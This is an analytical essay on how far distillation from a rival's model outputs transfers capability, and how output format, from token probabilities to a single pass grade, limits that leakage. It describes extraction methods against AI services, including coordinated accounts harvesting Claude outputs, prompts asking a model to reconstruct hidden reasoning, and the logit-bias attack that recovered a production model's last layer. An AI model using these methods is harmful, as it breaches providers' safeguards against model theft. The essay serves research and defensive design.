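But DeepSeek had to get the cold-start traces from somewhere, and it got them by running R1-Zero. It kept the attempts that were correct and readable, and had V3 and human annotators tidy them up. Reinforcement learning had produced the skill, and fine-tuning then passed it to a fresh copy of the base model. A rival with a teacher's traces could have skipped R1-Zero, which accounted for about two thirds of the $294,000 that Guo and colleagues report for the whole of R1's training after pretraining. That would have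 saved about eight days of computing on 512 processors. The larger saving would have been the time researchers spent finding out what works, which doesn't appear in the bill. (Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then, so skipping an equivalent run would now save more.)

Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes a similar recipe for the Chinese models of 2026. The teacher's outputs go into midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, where they give the student model an initial habit of reasoning. He thinks this is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude, since a model that learns to predict Claude's text will sometimes predict its name too. A fine-tuning set has on the order of a million prompts, and collecting good prompts is often harder than getting the answers. The laboratory still has to generate more examples,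 filter them, and run extensive reinforcement learning before its model approaches the level of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Lambert was responding to the analyst Ben Thompson, who had argued that laboratories now also use distillation during reinforcement learning and that it is becoming more important. Lambert thinks it is becoming less important, because the most capable models are too expensive to grade attempts throughout a large training run and model graders are messy anyway. He interprets DeepSeek's use of Claude for grading as a small experiment or as preparation for building its own grading model. He expects imitation's relative contribution to keep shrinking as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

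In his February article on Interconnects, he applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's figures. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. But he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange, and he thought this was enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 held about 20 billion tokens. His estimate may be too high, because the Olmo examples average fewer than 9,000 tokens even with full reasoning traces, and the US agencies mention only "billions of tokens" for all six companies.

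Lambert also doubts that a rival needs the strongest model as its teacher. The developers of Olmo 3 and of OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, had trouble getting any benefit from stronger teachers, and a smaller model often taught better. A rival might then do just as well with an open-weight model that it can query as much as it likes. MiniMax apparently disagreed, since it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. Whether a stronger teacher helps may depend on the kind of work. In February Lambert wrote that no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at agentic tasks, though he expected this advantage to fade within months.

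He and the US government disagree about Anthropic's Fable 5. In August he wrote that it had probably come out too late to influence Kimi K3. A month later the agencies listed it among the models that Moonshot had used for Kimi K2 and K3. Moonshot may have queried Fable 5 but got little out of it in time for K3's release.

Companies go to great lengths to collect outputs, even if these contribute little, partly because they are a cheap substitute for other things a laboratory lacks. Lambert describes them as a way to buy computing power. The Olmo 3 team used millions of processor-hours to generate its synthetic data, and a laboratory with too few processors can pay an American developer by the token instead. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, thinks they are mainly short of data. American developers pay firms such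 as Scale and Mercor, which hire engineers and consultants to write and check training examples, and China has no comparable industry. Xu expects that losing access to American outputs would set some independent laboratories back until China developed one. He thought companies inside large technology groups would suffer less because they have data from their own products. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba suggests that those companies want the outputs too.

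### New fields, where a few outputs can go a long way

Lambert makes an exception for fields in which the leader is far ahead and the rival has no training pipeline. In those fields, a quick round of distillation can bring what he called in February "massive performance boosts". His example in August was CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems on which American laboratories had a large lead.

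A little arithmetic shows why the first examples matter so much. Reinforcement learning needs at least one success in a group of attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* and makes 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}.$$

At *p* = 0.1% this chance is about 1.6%, so the model learns nothing about solving the problem from more than 98% of groups. If fine-tuning on a teacher's traces raises *p* to 5%, the chance rises to 56%. The student is still bad at the task, but it can now learn from more than half of the groups, and reinforcement learning can produce the rest of the improvement without the teacher.

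A rival can also get those first successes by using more computing power. At *p* = 0.1%, a thousand attempts per problem produce one success on average, and the rival can fine-tune its model on the successes. The computing power needed grows quickly as *p* falls, and the method fails if the model never succeeds.

The exception covers much of what a demonstrator would want to show. A demonstration is most convincing on tasks that the rival's own models can't do, because success on other tasks doesn't prove a lead. Those are also the tasks for which the rival has the fewest successes to learn from. So Lambert's argument should reassure a company that sells answers to everyday programming questions more than it reassures a laboratory that wants to prove it has a new ability.

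### What o1 gave away

A rival can also learn from a demonstration without training on any of the outputs, because it now knows that the capability is possible. OpenAI presented its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's reasoning from users, apart from a few examples in the announcement. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reported that DeepSeek had released a smaller preview of R1 by November. DeepSeek published R1 itself in January 2025, four months after o1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for o1.

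In its announcement, OpenAI told competitors that a model could reach such scores by reasoning at length and had learned to do so through reinforcement learning, but it did not explain how to set up the training. Guo and colleagues report that they tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and using a tree search modelled on the Go program AlphaGo, and that both approaches failed. DeepSeek could have learned from the announcement that the goal was achievable, but it still had to find a method.

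Knowing that somebody has succeeded is particularly useful when the first trials fail. Suppose a laboratory gives even odds that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning in large models, and thinks that even if it can, a trial with small models would fail 60% of the time. After a failed trial, it should put the chance at

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 1}=37.5\%.$$

A laboratory that has not seen o1 might well give up if its trials with a small model fail, while one that has seen o1 would be more inclined to blame the model's size and try a larger one. DeepSeek's early trials with small models failed and it moved on to larger ones, though it is not clear that o1 influenced the decision.

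The four months probably overstate how much the news sped up DeepSeek's work, because its researchers had already published the reinforcement learning method they later used for R1. They did so in early 2024, well before o1. DeepSeek then published how it trained R1, revealing far more than OpenAI had. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might owe something to R1.

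### The dispute over OpenAI's outputs

The other possible explanation for DeepSeek's speed is that it trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, as researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected. DeepSeek's researchers told referees at Nature, which published the R1 paper in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

Guo and colleagues were more open about the base model, V3-Base. They wrote that it had trained only on web pages and e-books, and that they had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining. But some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They also think the mathematics and code in the pretraining data exposed the model to a lot of written-out reasoning, which helped it produce plausible attempts for reinforcement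 learning to select from. R1-Zero had no fine-tuning, so it had no teacher's traces at that stage, but its base model had already trained on a good deal of other people's reasoning and some of ChatGPT's.

V3-Base can't have been trained on much of o1's output, because its knowledge ends in July 2024, before o1 was released. As a further check, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model released a month before o1. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 7.9%. This is good evidence that the method can work without any exposure to a reasoning model. It is weaker evidence about R1, because 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9% and the experiment doesn't show what DeepSeek put into R1's training data.

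DeepSeek has not published that data, so nobody outside the company can check. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work had persuaded him that DeepSeek's method probably didn't need them. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a commentary in the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence that faults the Nature paper for being opaque about its training data and hard to reproduce.

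DeepSeek's denial and the US agencies' later accusation could both be true. The denial concerns reasoning examples, whereas the agencies' entry for DeepSeek covers other kinds of work and leaves out o1. DeepSeek took some of R1's 200,000 non-reasoning examples from V3's fine-tuning data, and what it told the referees about copied reasoning doesn't establish where the 200,000 originally came from.

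### When the lead is a matter of months

Even if model outputs give a rival only a short head start, it may be worth a lot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long open-weight models take to match the scores of earlier proprietary ones. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If outputs from American models had saved Moonshot a month, the gap would have been about a third longer without them. Nobody has measured the actual saving.

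Lambert concedes much of this. He wrote in February that distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster than it otherwise would. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, from May, he says that stopping Chinese laboratories from extracting what the developers meant to hide, such as reasoning traces, is important to the American lead. He mostly objects there to calling this abuse "distillation", because the technique itself is standard. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly." Lambert's view is therefore close to Anthropic's claim that distillation saves time, though he doubts that the saving is crucial or easy to measure.

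The size of the head start would matter more if the leaders slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down to gain time for safety work. Chinese models draw partly on domestic talent, chips and data, and partly on American sources, including smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention among the American sources because it plausibly has a significant influence and is comparatively easy to fix. But a leader that slows down also stops producing stronger outputs for others to copy, so the rival would have to close the rest of the gap with its own reinforcement learning.

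Xu has suggested that letting some distillation continue might keep rivals behind. As Lambert relays the argument in *The distillation panic*, companies that rely on copying may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead, and cutting them off would force them to learn. This might be true of a laboratory that does little besides copying. It is hard to apply to DeepSeek, which developed and published a method that much of the field adopted, and Lambert himself credits Chinese laboratories with excellent systems for reinforcement learning. A student model can also overtake its teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to how well Anthropic distilled Opus into it.

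## The view that the format of a demonstration can limit the transfer

Anthropic and Lambert disagree about how useful a few million outputs are to a rival, but both are writing about commercial services, where the rival sees whatever a paying customer sees. A demonstrator can show less than that, and on a third view it largely decides how much capability transfers, because it sets the format.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) treats leakage in this way. It describes a distiller by the number of queries it can make, the number of distinct prompts it has, and its "interface profile", meaning everything it can send to the model and get back. The paper treats each part of that profile as a separate design choice by the provider.

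### From full probabilities to a single pass

The table lists the main formats, starting with the most revealing.

| Format | What the rival can check | What the rival can train on |
|---|---|---|
| Full token probabilities | How sure the model is of every token, and what else it might have written | A score for every token in the vocabulary at each position |
| Top few probabilities | The model's confidence and its main alternatives | Scores for the likeliest tokens, usually along with the text |
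| Reasoning traces with answers | Whether each step holds up | The whole procedure, often thousands of tokens per problem |
| Reasoning summaries with answers | Whether the answer is right and the approach makes sense | The answer and an outline of the approach |
| Answers alone | Whether the answer is right | The answer, which may be one number or a long program |
| Scores | How well the model did, if the rival trusts whoever marked the work | Almost nothing about how to do the tasks |
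| One pass or fail | Whether the model cleared an agreed bar | Nothing beyond the news that the feat is possible |

*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a model's top few output probabilities retain details of the input that are irrelevant to the question, and that a user can recover such details from text alone by asking repeatedly.

Showing only a model's answers, without its reasoning, withholds much more in some fields than in others. Every answer on the AIME mathematics contest is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information. A reasoning trace of 9,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry up to 150,000 bits, though in practice it carries far fewer because most tokens are predictable. But the answer to a programming task is a whole program, and a student model can learn from it token by token.

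A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, so 200 grades carry at most 200 bits, whichever tasks the rival chooses. This limit protects the demonstrator only if the grades are for the demonstrator's own model. A rival can't do much with a grade for an attempt it never sees, but it can use grades for its own model's attempts in training, like those DeepSeek's operators got from Claude.

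### Why a demonstrator can afford to show less

Countermeasures against distillation have to leave a commercial service useful. Anthropic wants ones that make Claude's outputs worse for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) formally model the same constraint by letting the teacher model alter its outputs only within a limit that keeps them close to its normal ones. They conclude that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

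A demonstrator has no customers to serve, so it only has to convince the rival that the capability exists, without having to give the rival anything it can use.

A rival may not need many questions to do that. Suppose it brings 20 new problems of a kind that its own best model solves 10% of the time. If the demonstrator's model were no better, it would have about a 7 in a million chance of solving ten or more. Twenty answers are a tiny fraction of a fine-tuning set like Olmo 3's. Testing twenty different skills would take several hundred questions, which is still not many.

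A supervised demonstration also involves a single, known rival, so the demonstrator can count its questions and refuse to answer the same one twice. Anthropic, by contrast, had to find the distillation campaigns among its ordinary customers, and when it bans one account, another replaces it. It notes that a typical prompt from these campaigns looks harmless on its own. The pattern shows only when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

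Restricting the format of a demonstration helps only if the rival can't reach the model in another way. If the demonstrator also sells access to the model, the rival can get answers through that access, as Chinese laboratories allegedly did through resellers. The argument is strongest for a model that its owner keeps internal, like the one OpenAI used for the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Why the rival will ask to see more

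A rival that sees less of a model's output has more reason to suspect a trick. Even if the rival chooses the tasks, a score alone could come from the best of many runs or from human experts. A rival that sees only the score also has to trust whoever marked the answers.

Random checks can replace some of this trust, but they also leak some of the answers. Suppose the model attempts 200 tasks, and the rival gets only the marks but may pick some answers at random to read. If the marker wrongly passed 20 of the 200, a rival that reads five answers has a 59% chance of missing all the bad ones. If it reads 30, the chance falls to about 3%, but it then has 30 answers it can train on, and it still can't tell from reading them whether a machine wrote them.

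A demonstrator therefore needs the least revealing format that the rival will still believe, and few formats may convince a suspicious rival.

### How much of a skill passes over in each format

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, compared several formats directly. They took Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 7,473 worked problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 4.0% to 44.6%. This fine-tuned model was the teacher. Each student started as the same small model without the mathematics training, so the 40.6 points that the teacher had gained were the skill to copy. The share that a student recovered is

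$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - 4.0}{44.6 - 4.0}.$$

The results are averages over three runs.

| What the student trained on | Accuracy | Share of the added skill |
|---|---|---|
| General text, with no teacher | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| The teacher's top probabilities on mathematics prompts | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| The teacher's full probabilities on mathematics prompts | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 worked solutions that the teacher wrote | 43.0% | 96.1% |
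| Worked solutions and probabilities | 45.7% | 102.6% |

The student learned hardly anything from the top probabilities. It scored 11.8%, which is within run-to-run variation of the score for a student trained on general text with no teacher. The student learned a good deal more from the full probabilities, the most revealing format in the first table, but still much less than from the solutions.

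This is because the students in the second and third rows were trained on the teacher's probabilities at each position in the prompts, but not on solutions the teacher wrote. The student trained on full probabilities closed 99% of the gap to the teacher's predictions on general text, yet had little more than half of the skill. Solving a problem requires writing a series of steps that build on each other, and only the worked solutions demonstrated this.

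Hiding the probabilities therefore protects little if the rival can read the text. The teacher draws the tokens of its text from those probabilities, so a few thousand solutions contain much of the same information, and they contain it where the teacher is solving the problem. Adding probabilities to the solutions raised the share from 96.1% to 102.6%, but this gain may be mostly noise, since results varied by about 2.6 points between runs. Hiding the text and leaving the probabilities visible doesn't help either, because a rival can pick a likely token, add it to the prompt, and repeat until it has the whole solution.

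Nie and colleagues also worked out exactly how much the top probabilities leave open. Suppose the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the interface shows relative scores for the top *K*. Let *Z* be the total weight of the visible tokens and *w* the weight of the last one shown. Each hidden token could weigh anything from nothing up to *w*, so the hidden tokens could together hold any share of the probability between zero and

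$$U_K = \frac{(V-K)\,w}{Z+(V-K)\,w}.$$

Two sets of probabilities that fit what the rival sees equally well can still differ, and the bound is the most they can differ in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any group of tokens. The bound is high because the teacher's vocabulary is so large, at 151,936 tokens. If the 20 visible tokens weigh 1 in total and the twentieth weighs only 0.00001, the hidden tokens could each weigh that much too, or about 1.52 in total, so the bound is 1.52/2.52, or about 0.60. Over 3,200 positions, the bound averaged 0.908 when the interface showed 20 tokens and was still 0.809 when it showed 100.

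The protection is usually weaker than these figures suggest. Many commercial interfaces that show token scores return actual probabilities, so the rival can add them up and calculate how much is missing. If it sees "even" at 0.70 and "always" at 0.25, the hidden tokens share the remaining 0.05, so the uncertainty can't exceed that. For this teacher, the hidden share averaged 0.176 with 20 tokens visible.

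In a second experiment, on short programming tasks, hiding most of the probabilities made no clear difference, unlike in the first. Fine-tuning raised the teacher's success rate from 2.0% to 29.0%. Students recovered 46.3% of that gain when trained on only the top probabilities, 44.4% when trained on all of them, and the whole gain when trained on generated solutions, which were again the best training material.

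The experiments support the view that format matters, since the share of the skill recovered ranged from 12% to 96% on the same mathematics prompts. But a demonstrator would be unlikely to use the formats that limited the transfer, because probabilities without solutions would do little to convince a rival. The solutions also included their reasoning, so the 96% belongs with the traces in the first table. Nie and colleagues did not test answers without reasoning on mathematics problems.

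It was also an easy case for copying, because teacher and student started from the same model and the teacher had itself learned the skill from worked solutions. It isn't surprising that 2,000 more solutions could pass the skill on. Nie and colleagues regard the results as closer to an upper bound, and leave open how much would transfer between models of different sizes or families. A skill that took months of reinforcement learning might need many more examples.

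### The 2024 extraction of a model's last layer

Probabilities can also reveal some of a model's parameters, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed with several OpenAI models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last layer of a language model turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary, every set of scores is a combination of the same *h* patterns. An attacker who collects full sets of scores for many prompts finds that after *h* of them, each new set is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can therefore work out *h*, the model's width, and can use the same data to recover the layer's parameters up to a linear transformation.

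OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The attackers used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a reference token, and subtracted the bias. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for one prompt. They recovered the whole last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000, but did not extract it. OpenAI had given permission, and both OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces.

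So ordinary access can reveal weights, though very few of them. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the last layer and no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. OpenAI could have removed the bias setting or added noise to the scores, but both remedies had drawbacks, since some customers use that setting to control what the model writes, and noise could make the model less useful. A demonstrator loses nothing by leaving such settings out, so it should do so. According to *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026), an interface that accepts a bias can disclose something about the scores through rounding even if it returns only text.

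### What the providers hide

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's reasoning from users. It wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. This required leaving the reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI couldn't train it to follow company policies, and it didn't want users to see reasoning that might break them. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interpreted "competitive advantage" as keeping other developers from training on the reasoning. As someone who builds software on these models, he was unhappy with the decision to hide it.

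OpenAI admitted that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. To make up for them, it taught the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. That must also have made the answers somewhat better training data.

The three main American providers now all withhold the full reasoning. OpenAI offers summaries on request and may ask an organisation to verify its identity first. It gives some customers the reasoning in encrypted form, so that the model can reuse it later in the conversation. If a customer passes the encrypted reasoning to a less capable model or to another organisation, OpenAI's servers remove it, as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Token probabilities are mostly no longer available either. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support them.

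Anthropic has steadily restricted access to its models' reasoning. In late 2025, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. Customers who needed more could contact the sales team, so even a commercial service can sometimes vary the format by customer. Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, lists no setting that returns the full reasoning, and its newer models omit even the summary unless the user asks for it. Some of these models may also refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer, which Anthropic labels "reasoning_extraction". According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 models, customers receive only summaries, although they pay for the full reasoning.

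The providers have thus moved most of the way down the list of formats, but they can't stop providing answers, because their customers pay for them. Only a demonstrator can move further down the list, to scores or a single pass.

### Where the three views part

Whether that would be enough depends on four questions, on which the views differ.

- **How many outputs does it take to pass on a skill?** Anthropic stresses the millions that rivals collected, while Lambert thinks that small numbers matter mostly in fields new to the rival. A cap on questions protects the demonstrator only if the number needed to teach is well above the number needed to convince.
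- **Does hiding the reasoning protect the skill?** Providers act as if it helps. But Anthropic found that DeepSeek's operators had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, and Allouah and colleagues found that students learn something even from summaries.
- **Can a demonstrator alter the outputs so that they convince a reader but do not teach a model?** If this antidistillation works, the rival could read full answers at little risk to the demonstrator.
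- **Can a demonstrator prove strength without showing any outputs?** If it can, and the rival believes the result, Anthropic and Lambert could both be right about commercial services and the demonstrator would still have little to fear.

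## How much skill a given number of outputs transfers

Ordinary sampling statistics determine how many answers a rival needs to judge a model, but how many it needs for training depends heavily on the rival's own model. Published training sets range from a thousand examples to over a million, and the smallest are uncomfortably close to the number of answers a fair test requires.

### How many questions a fair test takes

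Suppose the rival draws *n* questions at random from a large pool of tasks of one kind, and the model solves a share *p* of them. With 95% confidence, the model's true success rate lies within about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of *p*. The margin is widest when the model solves half the questions. For 400 questions it is then 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or 4.9 percentage points. A hundred questions would give a margin of about 10 points, and it takes 1,600 to get down to 2.5.

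Twenty hard problems can show a rival whether the model beats its own. Measuring how far ahead the model is in one field takes about 400 answers, and the same precision in ten fields would take 4,000. That is still far fewer than in the reported campaigns. DeepSeek's, the smallest that Anthropic described, involved 150,000 exchanges, 375 times as many as a 400-question test.

The formula also shows how rough many published scores are. AIME has 30 problems, so a score of 50% from one attempt at each has a margin of error of about 18 points.

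### What a thousand traces can do

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a reasoning model and settled on fine-tuning with 1,000 examples. They first gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. Then they removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and sampled from the rest across 50 subjects, favoring long traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on the 1,000 selected examples in 26 minutes using 16 processors.

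The student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. When the program also added the word "Wait" to the student's reasoning each time it would have stopped, making it continue, the AIME score reached 56.7%. The Gemini teacher scored 60.0% on AIME.

Training on all 59,000 traces gave a score of 53.3% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for the chosen thousand, a difference well within the noise. A thousand traces picked at random gave only 36.7%. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than their number, although the chosen thousand led the random thousand by only four problems out of 30 (15 to 11).

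A rival would probably need more than a thousand queries to do this, because Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59 times as many traces as they used, and they needed the traces to see which were long. But a rival can do much of the selection beforehand by checking which questions its own models fail. A sceptical rival would choose its test questions this way anyway. Four hundred hard and varied questions would therefore make both a good test and a good small training set, provided the demonstrator shows the reasoning along with the answers.

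### What larger training sets add

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) scaled the same kind of training up to 1.2 million examples. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned a family of smaller models on 800,000 examples from R1. The table combines the AIME 2024 scores from both papers with those that Muennighoff and colleagues report, for students of two sizes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

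| Training examples | Student with 7 billion parameters | Student with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| 1,000 from Gemini, carefully chosen | – | 50.0% |
| 17,000 from R1 | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| 114,000 from R1 | 29.3% | – |
| 100,000 from QwQ-32B, carefully chosen | 54.3% | – |
| 800,000 from R1 | 55.5% | 72.6% |
| 1.2 million from QwQ-32B, carefully chosen | 69.0% | – |

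The questions, the exact starting models and the teams that ran the tests all differ, so this isn't a controlled series. For example, Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student at 51.3%, four points below DeepSeek's own figure. But some of the differences in results are too large to be explained this way. Seventeen thousand traces more than doubled the larger student's score but didn't improve the smaller one's. The smaller student needed a hundred thousand good examples to get as far as the larger one did with a thousand.

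The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much skill they transfer. Training on 100,000 examples chosen by Guha and colleagues improved the smaller student about as much as training on 800,000 of DeepSeek's. They ran more than a thousand experiments to find which choices help, changing one step at a time and usually training on 31,600 examples. One or two good sources of questions worked better than a mixture of many, and hard questions worked better than random ones. Training on traces from QwQ-32B gave better results than training on traces from R1, by about two points on average, although R1 is the stronger model on most of their tests.

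They could also ask the teacher the same question 16 times and train on all the answers, which worked about as well as using new questions. Their 1.2 million examples therefore came from only about 75,000 questions. A demonstrator who refuses to answer a question twice would deny a rival this easy way to multiply its training examples.

The gains tail off faster in some fields than in others. On AIME 2025, the smaller student's score rose from 8.0% to 41.0% with the first 100,000 examples, and the other 1.1 million added only 12 points. On programming problems, it gained about 10 points from the first 100,000 examples and 21 from the rest, perhaps because only a fifth of the examples were about code. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very specialised knowledge, its score fell from 12.7% before training to 10.2% after all 1.2 million examples.

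### Copying compared with trial and error

DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. It trained one copy on the 800,000 examples from R1. It trained another with no teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The last row adds the thousand traces from *s1* for comparison.

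| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 1,000 traces from Gemini | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% | – |

The student that copied R1 did better on every test, and much better in contest mathematics and programming. More surprisingly, a model trained for 26 minutes on a thousand traces did about as well as the one that went through the whole reinforcement learning run. Muennighoff and colleagues started from a version of the model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, but that small advantage is far too small to explain the difference in effort.

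The comparison favors distillation more than a contest between leading laboratories would, because reinforcement learning works much better on large models, as R1-Zero showed. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing frontier may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A rival could also combine the two methods. DeepSeek didn't apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, but expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

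### Drawing out a skill and teaching a new one

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that a thousand traces can have such a large effect because the student could already reason, having been pretrained on large amounts of written-out reasoning, and fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes from this result that the capability is latent in the pretrained model.

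A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems when it works through them slowly and checks its steps, but does this on only one attempt in ten. The rest of the time it writes a quick answer, which is right 20% of the time. Its overall score is

$$0.1\times 0.7+0.9\times 0.2=25\%.$$

If a model solves 70% of math problems when it works slowly and 20% when it doesn't, training it to work slowly nine times out of ten raises its score to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 65%. The score rises because the model uses its better method more often, not because it has learned new mathematics.

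A few hundred traces may be enough for this kind of change because they all demonstrate the same habit of trying and checking, whatever the subject, so training makes much the same correction over and over. But a fact or technique that is new to the student may appear in one trace out of a thousand, and the other 999 don't help teach it. If a field uses 2,000 techniques that the student lacks, and the student needs ten examples of each, the rival needs 20,000 examples even if it wastes none.

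Several findings fit the idea that traces mostly draw out abilities the student already has. Only 53.6% of the thousand solutions in *s1* were correct, yet training on them worked well, and Guha and colleagues gained nothing by filtering out wrong answers. A wrong solution can still show how to check one's work, even if it is useless for learning a fact. When Guha and colleagues cut the self-checking out of 12,000 traces, the student's average score fell from 51.4% to 26.3%, though the cut also removed much else, shortening the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 300. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam stayed flat, as one would expect if traces bring out a way of working but add little knowledge.

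The distinction is a matter of degree. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has the skill in some sense, but one that solves it half the time has much more of it. The distinction still matters a great deal to a demonstrator, because the same 400 answers could bring out most of a skill in one rival's model and almost none of it in another's. The demonstrator usually can't tell which will happen, because that depends on how the rival pretrained its model. A skill is probably easy to draw out if the demonstrator produced it by reinforcement learning on a base model much like the rival's, but probably not if it depends on a much larger pretraining run or on private data.

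### Strong teachers and weak students

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the student's strength more directly in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They had one teacher solve 7,500 mathematics problems in long traces, with much trying and checking, and another write short solutions to the same problems. They then trained ten students of different sizes on each set. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests for four of the Qwen2.5 students.

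| Student's parameters | After long traces | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The long traces gave worse results for the small students and much better results for the largest. The strength of the teacher had a similar but weaker effect. The smallest students did better with a 3-billion-parameter teacher than with one of 72 billion, while students with 7 billion parameters or more always did better with the larger one. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics did much better with the long traces than the general model of the same size, so Li and colleagues think that small students mainly lack knowledge of the subject. They also found that the words fine-tuning changed most were largely stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". This again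 suggests that a student learns a manner of reasoning and has to supply the mathematics itself.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well students can follow a teacher before any training. Each student was shown the first quarter, half or three quarters of a correct solution and had to finish it. On the same 1,000 solutions, a student with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion did so 91.9% of the time. Nearly all of the difference came from the half of the solutions that were hardest for the smallest student.

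Engineers at Apple found a more general form of the problem. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss in predicting ordinary text, where lower is better. In simplified form, they found that the student's loss follows

$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

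where *L_T* is the teacher's loss, *N* is the number of parameters in the student, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *A*, *B* and the exponents are constants that they fitted to the results. The factor *g* depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved without one, and it grows as the teacher improves.

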